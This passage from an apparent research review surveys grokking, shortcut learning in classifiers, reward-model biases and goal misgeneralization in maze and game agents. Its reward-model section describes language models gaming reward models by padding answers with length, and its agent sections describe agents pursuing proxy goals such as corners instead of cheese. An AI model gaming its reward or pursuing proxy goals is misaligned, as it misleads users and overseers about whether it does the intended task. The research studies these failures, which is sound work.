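| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | 599 | 602 | 0 |
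| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | – |

The measured times include the steps needed to memorize the data, so the formula does well for weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0. The runs at 0.01 failed to grok, but they stopped after 15,000 steps. With a norm ratio like the one at 0.1, the formula would give about 97,000 steps, so these failures do not show that such networks never grok.

Too much weight decay keeps the network from reaching the large norm that memorizing requires. At a weight decay of 2.0, the average norms before and after grokking are nearly equal, so the law predicts no delay and doesn't explain why three runs grokked after more than 40,000 steps.

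The optimizer and the task matter too. Plain SGD with a weight decay of 1.0 failed in all five runs, because the weights shrank to almost nothing before the network had memorized anything. In 15 runs on sparse parity, a task whose answer depends on only a few of many input bits, the networks learned the training and test examples at about the same time.

The formula needs $V_{\text{post}}$, which is known only after a network has grokked. Truong and colleagues also built a predictor that uses only information available by the time the network has memorized its data. Its estimates of the delay were off by 35% on average.

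### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because the best-known run by Power and colleagues did not use it. But Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without some form of regularization.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues traced many such failures to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its scores. When the right answer scores about 17 above the others, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to exactly zero. The gradient for the right answer then disappears and learning stalls.

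"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" tested networks with a slower-growing replacement for the function that turns scores into probabilities. These networks grokked without weight decay on three common tasks, although their norms rose substantially. In another experiment, removing the part of each update that only rescales the scores let networks generalize without the usual delay.

Grokking can happen while the weight norm rises, so it doesn't always require shrinking weights. Efficiency could still explain it, because a network can become more efficient as its norm grows if its scores grow faster. The maximum-margin theorems describe a bias like this in gradient descent itself. Varma and colleagues speculate that such an implicit bias adds to the effect of weight decay, and they call their explanation incomplete without it.

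Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They argue that the network first fits the data with its initial features, much as a linear model would (lazy training), and later learns new features that produce the general solution (rich training). They expect generalization to be delayed if the initial features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and the dataset is large enough to learn from but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

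These explanations can be combined. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, then a slow phase that reduces the weight norm and leads to the rich solution. In *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), controlling the weight norm at the start of training produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Yet *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization unclear.

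*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) isolates the slow phase in linear models. As in linear regression, the training data never move the weights in some directions that affect predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay moves the weights in those directions, at a rate that Kim calculates exactly. In modular addition, the measured delay scaled as predicted. The theory does not cover grokking without weight decay, the learning of new features or the abruptness of the jump in test accuracy.

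### A general rule that fails on new facts

In modular arithmetic experiments, the test examples come from the same table as the training examples. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether grokked networks could also apply a rule to facts that had never been used with that rule in training.

One task was composition, which means chaining two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Wang and colleagues generated random facts linking 2,000 invented entities and trained the network on every fact. They also trained it on some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of facts, drawing both facts in each pair from the same 95% of the set. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

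The model fitted the training set in about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy on unseen conclusions from the first group of facts was at most 9%, but it rose to nearly 100% with about 50 times as much training. Accuracy on conclusions from the second group was still zero after 2 million steps.

The reason is the circuit, in which lower layers look up the first fact and upper layers look up the second. The upper layers need their own copy of every fact they use, and training only pushes them to store facts that serve as the second step in some training example. The network has learned to chain facts, but its upper layers cannot find facts that never served as that second step. On another task, comparing the attributes of two entities, grokked networks did generalize to the second group.

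Wang and colleagues also question whether dataset size is the critical quantity. When they enlarged the invented world but kept the ratio of conclusions to single facts fixed, the relative delay hardly changed. Raising the ratio shortened the delay. This fits the efficiency account, because the memorizing circuit must store each additional conclusion, while the general circuit stores at most two copies of each fact.

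### Grokking in language model pretraining

Language models see most of their pretraining text only about once, which makes memorizing harder to separate from generalizing. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levels off and accuracy on related benchmark questions jumps later. They found no moment at which the whole model grokked.

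This jump is partly a result of their method. They grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to get them consistently right, so accuracy within each group has to rise at that checkpoint. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the pattern.

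In a cleaner comparison, Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they identified the phrase that determines which sentence is correct and checked whether it had appeared word for word in the training text. For five types of grammatical rule, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs with familiar phrases than on pairs with unfamiliar ones. Randomly dividing the same pairs into two groups rarely produced as long a lag.

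This is evidence that models learn some grammatical rules after they have learned particular phrases. It doesn't show how common such delays are, because the study selected rules that the models learned within its 2,000 training steps and then dropped one that showed no delay. The test compares familiar phrases with unfamiliar ones, so it provides no evidence about which of two general rules a model would learn.

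### A hypothesis about goals

The efficiency account suggests a hypothesis about goals. What follows is speculation with invented numbers, not an experimental result.

Suppose following lamps costs the parcel robot 10 units of norm. Each delivery with a misplaced lamp is an exception, which a lamp follower has to memorize at a cost of 2. Following nameplates costs 50, because the network has to learn to read, but it requires no exceptions. With $m$ exceptions, nameplates are cheaper if

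$$10 + 2m > 50,$$

so the switch comes at 20 exceptions. If one delivery in a hundred has a misplaced lamp, the robot reaches this number after 2,000 deliveries. If one in a thousand does, it takes 20,000. If lamps are never misplaced, the switch never comes.

Ordinary deliveries do not count toward the 20, which is the main difference from grokking. A memorized table fails on new examples from the same source, so it needs another entry for each one. The lamp rule, like the nameplate rule, handles any number of ordinary deliveries without getting more complex. More data of the same kind can therefore lead a model that memorizes to generalize, but it gives no reason to replace a proxy goal with the intended one.

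The exceptions also have to be varied. If lamps are misplaced only on Fridays, the network can learn "follow lamps, except on Fridays". This rule might take 16 units in total, whether there are 20 exceptions or 2,000, so the robot would keep the proxy goal for the rest of the week.

Something similar to ungrokking could also happen to learned goals. A robot might learn the intended goal from data with many exceptions to the proxy, then continue training on data without any. Both goals would fit the new data, but the intended one would require larger weights, so weight decay could slowly bring back the proxy.

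The linear robot with the stronger lamp signal, which fits its data whenever $a + 2b = 1$, is an exact example of this. Suppose it starts out following only nameplates, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. As it trains on ordinary deliveries, weight decay moves it toward the smallest weights that fit, about $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1, it begins to follow lamps over nameplates after about 10,000 steps. Its deliveries in the first office are correct throughout.

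One agent described by Shah and colleagues fits the hypothesis but does not test it. The agent got rewards for eating apples and needed shields only while monsters were nearby. When trained on 25-step episodes, it tended to keep preferring shields after the monsters were gone, even though its training data contained enough information to distinguish this goal from the intended one. Training on 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, fixed this. But no one measured how large a weight norm each goal required, and the longer episodes may have helped for other reasons.

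The forum post *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* speculates about whether a circuit that optimizes for something could emerge in a reinforcement learner that memorizes a complex policy and then keeps training. Even if efficiency favored such a circuit, several objectives could fit the same training, and something would still have to determine which one it optimized for.

### Two grammatical rules that both generalize

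The experiments that come closest to testing the hypothesis concern grammar. To turn a statement into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary, gives the same result here. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the simpler one wrongly moves "doesn't". Both rules apply to any number of new sentences, just as both of the robot's goals apply to new parcels.

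In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on questions for which both rules work, then tested them on sentences where only the correct one does. Earlier studies had stopped training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences stopped improving. At that point, average accuracy on the new sentences was below 40%. With much longer training, it rose to 80% or more. A model can therefore switch from one general rule to another late in training, with no visible change on familiar sentences.

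Networks of medium depth usually learned the correct rule, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. The norm of a network's weights did not predict whether it would switch to this rule. The shallow networks had the largest norms, adjusted for depth, but the norms of all the networks kept growing during training. How closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree, like the diagrams linguists use to show which words belong together, was a better predictor.

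The networks in these experiments usually practice copying statements as well as forming questions. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that whether they learn the correct rule for questions depends on which statements they copy. Some statements have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the second unicorn sentence. When the copying task included no such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. When it included only such statements, most seeds learned it.

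With a mixture of statements, the result varied by seed. Some runs settled on one rule and ended at either 100% or 0% on the new sentences, while others kept moving between the two. All runs scored perfectly on familiar kinds of sentences.

The copied statements were not questions, so they were not exceptions to the simpler question rule, and counting exceptions leaves out any effect they had on which rule was learned. Qin and colleagues argue that tracking subjects and verbs across a clause makes a tree-like computation more efficient. If so, learning to copy may have provided most of what the correct question rule needs, leaving little more to learn. Similarly, a parcel robot that also had to sort mail would already be able to read. Following nameplates might then require only 5 more units, compared with 10 for following lamps, and the robot could learn the intended goal even if no lamps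 were misplaced.

No published experiment appears to have tested the exception-counting hypothesis on an agent's goals. Some agents in small environments change goals in steps, and in some fine-tuned language models broad misbehavior is more efficient than narrow misbehavior. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could train agents with different numbers of varied exceptions and measure how much norm each goal needs on its own, as Varma and colleagues did for their two circuits. They could then predict how many exceptions it should take for the agents to switch goals, and check that adding ordinary cases does not lower that number.

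## Experiments on shortcuts in classifiers and reward models

The grammar experiments tested which of two rules a network learns when both fit its training data. Researchers have run many more tests of this kind on classifiers. They build or find a dataset in which an intended feature and a shortcut both predict the label, train a network on it, and then test the network on examples where the two predict different labels. They usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any group of test examples with the same label and shortcut, such as water birds photographed on land.

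### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. For one feature, a single threshold separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

To see which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features at once left it unchanged. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet when the simple feature was absent, the same kinds of networks learned to use the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

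The pattern also held for images. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

In another test, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the complex features always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. Simplicity bias can therefore lead a network to learn a proxy even when the intended rule fits the data better.

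These results also show limits to how far the maximum-margin theorem extends, because a classifier that used all 50 features would have had a much larger margin than the one the networks learned.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) confirms the effect for strong, simple shortcuts. Its networks relied almost exclusively on shortcuts such as background brightness or watermark opacity. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data, because there is no general definition of a "feature" for natural data.

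### What makes a feature win

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often it gives the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their synthetic data, the intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time. When they made the shortcut available enough by scaling it up in the input, networks relied on it more than on the intended feature, even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

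Linear models had little bias in these experiments, unlike the linear parcel robot, which followed the stronger signal. The robot's two features both predicted the reward perfectly, so many weightings fit its data. In these experiments the features were noisy and only one weighting was best, so a linear model could learn it whatever the scale of the inputs.

Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that a wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's size in the input and $\mu$ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature if that feature is more than 1.24 times as large as the other. The rule predicts which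 feature the network is more sensitive to, but not by how much.

In images, a feature's availability can be the number of pixels it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors each predicted the label. The network favored the larger shape even when its color was less predictive. On Waterbirds, where most water birds appear in front of water, enlarging the bird or removing the background's color made the network rely more on the bird.

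A shortcut can also delay learning of the intended feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of bits. In one setup, the intended feature was whether an even number of ten particular bits were −1, and the shortcut was whether an even number of four other bits were −1. The two features agreed in a share $\lambda$ of the training examples. The networks learned the shortcut first, and they took longer to learn the intended feature when the shortcut was simpler or $\lambda$ was higher.

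The size of the errors explains the delay:

1. Once a network has learned the shortcut, its best strategy is to give probability $\lambda$ to the label that the shortcut predicts.
2. Its error is then $1 - \lambda$ on examples where the features agree and $\lambda$ where they disagree, which averages $2\lambda(1 - \lambda)$.
3. A network that has learned nothing has an average error of 1/2.
4. The gradient for the intended feature is therefore $4\lambda(1 - \lambda)$ times what it would be without the shortcut.

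This factor is 0.36 when the features agree 90% of the time and 0.04 when they agree 99% of the time. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks still learned the intended feature perfectly at 99% agreement. With limited data, the delay led to worse final performance. However, networks don't always learn the shortcut first. When the two features were similarly complex, networks learned them together, so several methods that look for exceptions to the shortcut in a network's early mistakes failed.

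The amount of data also affects which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Using a rule $p$ to encode the labels of $N$ examples costs

$$L(p) + N\,D(p) \ \text{ bits},$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the rule and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions require. If the shortcut takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe but wastes 0.05 more bits per example, the intended rule becomes cheaper after 20,000 examples. This resembles the free energy formula, with description length in place of the LLC.

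Marty and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of digits. The label depended on whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5, and color was the shortcut. To estimate the complexity of each rule, they trained separate networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They then predicted the dataset size at which ordinary networks would switch from color to shape. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The exception-counting hypothesis about goals still lacks a test of this kind, although features in real tasks rarely separate so cleanly.

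Some images also had watermarks that were harder to learn than the digit's shape but predicted the label better in training. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the watermarks when they had more data, so more data did not always help. For goals, this means that extra training can replace a simple proxy with the intended goal, and later replace the intended goal with a complex proxy if that proxy earns slightly more reward in training.

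### Larger models

Double descent curves did not show whether larger networks rely more on shortcuts. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and CelebA in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). On CelebA, the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender. They gave extra weight to the rare groups in which the shortcut fails, such as blond men. As the networks grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for large ones. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit all the training data. Without the extra weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

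Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorization. A small network cannot memorize the heavily weighted exceptions, so it must learn a feature that also works for them. A large network can use the shortcut for most examples and memorize the rest. In simulations, making all groups the same size stopped larger models from doing worse on the groups that had been rare. Discarding most of the common examples also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

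Later work has partly reversed the finding for pretrained models. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned image and language models of several sizes and found that larger ones generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. On two datasets, repeating examples of the rarer class or giving them more weight made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, probably because the models memorized the few examples of the rarest group.

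*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports an audit of 194 models that connect images with text and concludes that size alone does not solve the problem either. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that most of the pretrained image models they tested rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the center.

### Features that a network learns but does not use

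A network that gives the wrong answer when the shortcut fails may still represent the intended feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network scored 94%.

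They then kept everything in the network except its last layer, which combines the learned features into an answer. They trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. The table shows the results for two image datasets and two text datasets.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
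| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (is a comment toxic?) | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because the shortcut does help on ordinary examples.

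This changes how to interpret the experiments by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on similar two-part images, and some had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Training a new last layer could often recover the intended feature even from those networks. This method failed when the shortcut was perfectly reliable and far simpler than the intended feature, as with digits above cars and trucks.

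Qiu and colleagues found a likely mechanism. As in the exclusive-or network that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied, separate neurons learned the two features, and the shortcut neurons remained if the shortcut was reliable enough in training. Retraining the last layer reduced the weights on those neurons.

Retraining a network's last layer can improve worst-group accuracy even when the new data seem as unbalanced as the original training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) attributed the improvement mainly to better group balance. They had suspected implicit bias, because gradient descent on the last layer should approach a maximum-margin classifier. In their experiments, however, the last layer approached that solution extremely slowly, and the margin was a poor guide to accuracy on the groups. Retraining gave no improvement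 when the groups had exactly the same proportions as in training. Two earlier methods had succeeded mainly because they balanced the groups indirectly, one by making the classes equally common and the other by giving more weight to examples on which the original network did badly.

Retraining the last layer also fails if the network never learned the intended feature. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), it did not repair language models that had first trained on text with little variety. Good features were also fragile, as performance fell when models that had trained on varied text continued training on less varied text.

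A probe that finds "what the user wants" inside a model therefore does not show that the model acts on it. Kirichenko and colleagues could redirect their networks only because they had examples in which the shortcut failed, and they had to know what the shortcut was to collect those examples.

### When pretraining reverses the preference

Pretraining changes which features a model can easily extract, so it can also change which feature the model relies on. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on different amounts of text. They fine-tuned each version on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label. In one task, the training sentences contained "the" exactly when their main verb ended in "-ing". They then tested the models on sentences where the two features predicted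 different labels.

Most of the models could learn either feature when it was the only one that worked, but nearly all preferred the surface feature when both did. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the fine-tuning examples with ones where only the grammatical feature gave the right label:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of such examples at which the preference switched |
|---|---|
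| 1 million | Not fully switched at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already switching at 0% |

Models thus learned to represent grammatical features long before they preferred them. Even the model with the most pretraining often chose the surface feature. The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length but strongly preferred to rely on whether a sentence was in title case.

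Marty and colleagues suggest an explanation. If, during pretraining, a model has already learned most of what the intended rule requires, it needs few extra bits to learn the rule during fine-tuning. Similarly, Lovering and colleagues, in work summarized in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), found that the amount of fine-tuning data a model needed before it used the intended feature depended on how easy that feature was to extract relative to the shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same kind of bias when the training signal is a reward.

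It may be possible to measure this ease before fine-tuning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), fine-tuned models generalized better when a linear probe could already read the relevant knowledge from the pretrained model, and their wrong answers tended to match the probe's. Measurements made before fine-tuning thus predicted behavior on new inputs, although they concerned factual relations rather than goals.

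Later training stages can shift preferences further. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose examples fit two different rules. On tasks about pairs of texts, the base model tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use the intended meaning.

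Fine-tuning on cases where shortcuts fail can also help with shortcuts absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two models that process images and text improved on new types of shortcut after fine-tuning on varied examples of other types, but they became less accurate on ordinary images.

Together, these results suggest that pretraining favors the intended feature when it makes that feature about as easy to extract as the shortcut. Pretraining plausibly does this for "what the user wants", which pretraining text discusses often. But a model also learns from the same text what teachers, reviewers and other graders tend to approve of, which makes a proxy based on approval easier to extract too.

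### Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model is a network that grades answers during fine-tuning. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers for which people have said which one they prefer. It gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the probability it assigns to a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

A reward model is a classifier that scores a language model's answers. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high scores, so the reward model's shortcuts become part of the training signal.

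Length is the best-known shortcut. People tend to choose longer answers in preference data, partly because these are often more complete. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models often favor longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and may favor lists where ordinary prose would be better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also names the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks among the cues that can affect scores.

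Surface cues such as length do not always raise a reward model's score. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a collection of answers used to test reward models, for surface features that predict which answer is better. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting mostly predicted the worse answers. A reward model trained on similar data could learn to penalize length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, while some of the best current models overcorrect and give wordy answers lower scores even when they are correct.

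A weak shortcut in a reward model can have a large effect on the model it trains. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a real improvement and 0.1 points for every 100 extra words. If the answers in a typical preference pair differ by 50 words, length adds only 0.05 points and rarely changes which answer scores higher. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model can gain 1 point by adding 1,000 words, which may be easier than improving the answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which this kind of training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

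Removing one shortcut is difficult because several usually occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers correct for a single cue, training pressure moves to others. It also describes experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on questions for which people wanted the longer answer. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the models often share the same errors, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes.

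Graders that follow a written list of criteria can have the same weakness. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which criteria for what an answer should include made up 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and answers grew longer during training.

The reward model thus learns the proxy by misgeneralizing from preference labels that may all be correct. The language model then learns from this faulty reward, so its long answers are specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization.

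### Label rules and goals

A classifier gives one answer per input, and its answer does not affect what it sees next. A network that recognizes water birds by the water in the picture does nothing to make more pictures of water appear. Shortcut experiments therefore cannot show whether a model would take several steps to reach a proxy, find another route when the first is blocked, or give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Researchers can test for these behaviors using agents in small environments.

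Classifiers can also mix features in a way that agents often cannot. A network shown a water bird on land can combine the two cues and output 60% confidence. A parcel robot has to drive to one desk, so a small change in how it weighs nameplates and lamps can send it to a different desk.

Experiments on reward models are more relevant to goals than experiments on classifiers, because reward models are used to train language models that can act over many steps. But a language model that writes long answers may do so out of habit or to get a high score. Its text will be the same in either case until the grader rewards something different and the model has information about the change.

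## Experiments with agents in small environments

An agent in a video game or maze takes many steps to reach its target, so researchers can move the target after training and watch where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues did this in Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. Because the levels keep changing, an agent has to learn skills that work in new levels and can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

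### CoinRun, mazes and keys

In CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier, the agent avoids enemies and obstacles and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places after training, the agent usually missed it, but less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin had some influence on its behavior. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often, and higher percentages reduced the misses further.

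They found similar failures in three other tasks:

| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line as the target | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

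In the maze with a line, the training levels gave no reason to favor color over shape, so the 89%, from 102 trials, directly measures the inductive bias of this network and training method. In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up one key, so half the keys in the test levels were useless. The agent sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect keys because it could achieve this goal more often than the intended one.

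A proxy can persist even when it is unreliable in training. In another version of the cheese maze, the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues applied their statistical test for goal-directed behavior to policies in a small grid, to check that such failures concern goals rather than competence. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the old target was pursuing some goal, and 0.07 for a policy that wandered aimlessly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also requires low reward but does not specify how low.

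### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

The training method in these experiments uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. These estimates help evaluate the actor's choices during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies in CoinRun.

The researchers first showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. The actor kept running right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

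The critic's proxy was therefore the wall, and the actor's was moving right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's reward estimates would have made the wrong prediction.

### An agent that mixes goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the maze networks in detail. During training, the cheese could appear anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

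Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and tried to predict the agent's choice. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese if:

- the cheese was close to the corner;
- the cheese was few steps from the fork;
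- the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line, even through walls.

The third effect would be surprising in an agent whose only goal was to get reward soon, because only the number of steps affects how soon the reward comes. But the evidence for the effect is weak. Peli Grietzer reported in a follow-up post that leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

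The effect of the corner is clearer. In an earlier blog post about the same network, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) describe a maze in which the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it ignored cheese two squares off its route but farther from the corner. They first described the agent as combining two goals, "get the cheese" and "go to the top right", but later called this a mistake because in some mazes the agent did neither.

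Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and 11 of them track this position. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to draw the agent to a chosen spot.

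These channels may represent where the cheese is rather than how much it matters to the agent, as a commenter on the blog post objected. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) suggests that the failure may come from specific channels that are unreliable in unfamiliar mazes. If so, the agent may sometimes go to the corner because it fails to detect the cheese.

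### Inductive bias as a tie-breaker

The trained maze agent often went to the corner, even though doing so did not maximize reward in training. The cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region during training, so an agent that only went to the corner would usually have missed it. If the candidate policies are "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", this is a counterexample to the way people sometimes describe inductive bias, as a tie-breaker among the policies that earn the most reward.

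The tie-breaker view works better when applied to whole policies instead of named goals. An agent that heads for the corner, then turns toward the cheese once the cheese is near, can earn close to full reward in training. In new mazes, it would behave much like the agent that was actually trained. But someone could have predicted this only by including the mixed policy among the candidates.

The view that simplicity only breaks ties between equally good policies also leaves out the cases, predicted by the free energy formula, where a simpler policy is favored over a better one until there is enough data.

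### Cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested this prediction in a simpler environment. A mouse moves up, down, left or right on a 13-by-13 grid with walls around the edge, which leaves 121 open squares. If it reaches a piece of cheese in $T$ steps, it earns $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes earn more reward. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

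A mixing parameter $\alpha$ controls how often the cheese can leave the top left corner. With probability $1 - \alpha$ the cheese is in the corner, and with probability $\alpha$ it is on a random square. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. The network started from random weights and typically went through three phases:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
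2. It takes a shortest path to the corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

In each phase the policy and its regret stayed nearly constant for a long time, and then both changed quickly. To measure complexity, Elliott and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) in 25 runs:

| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
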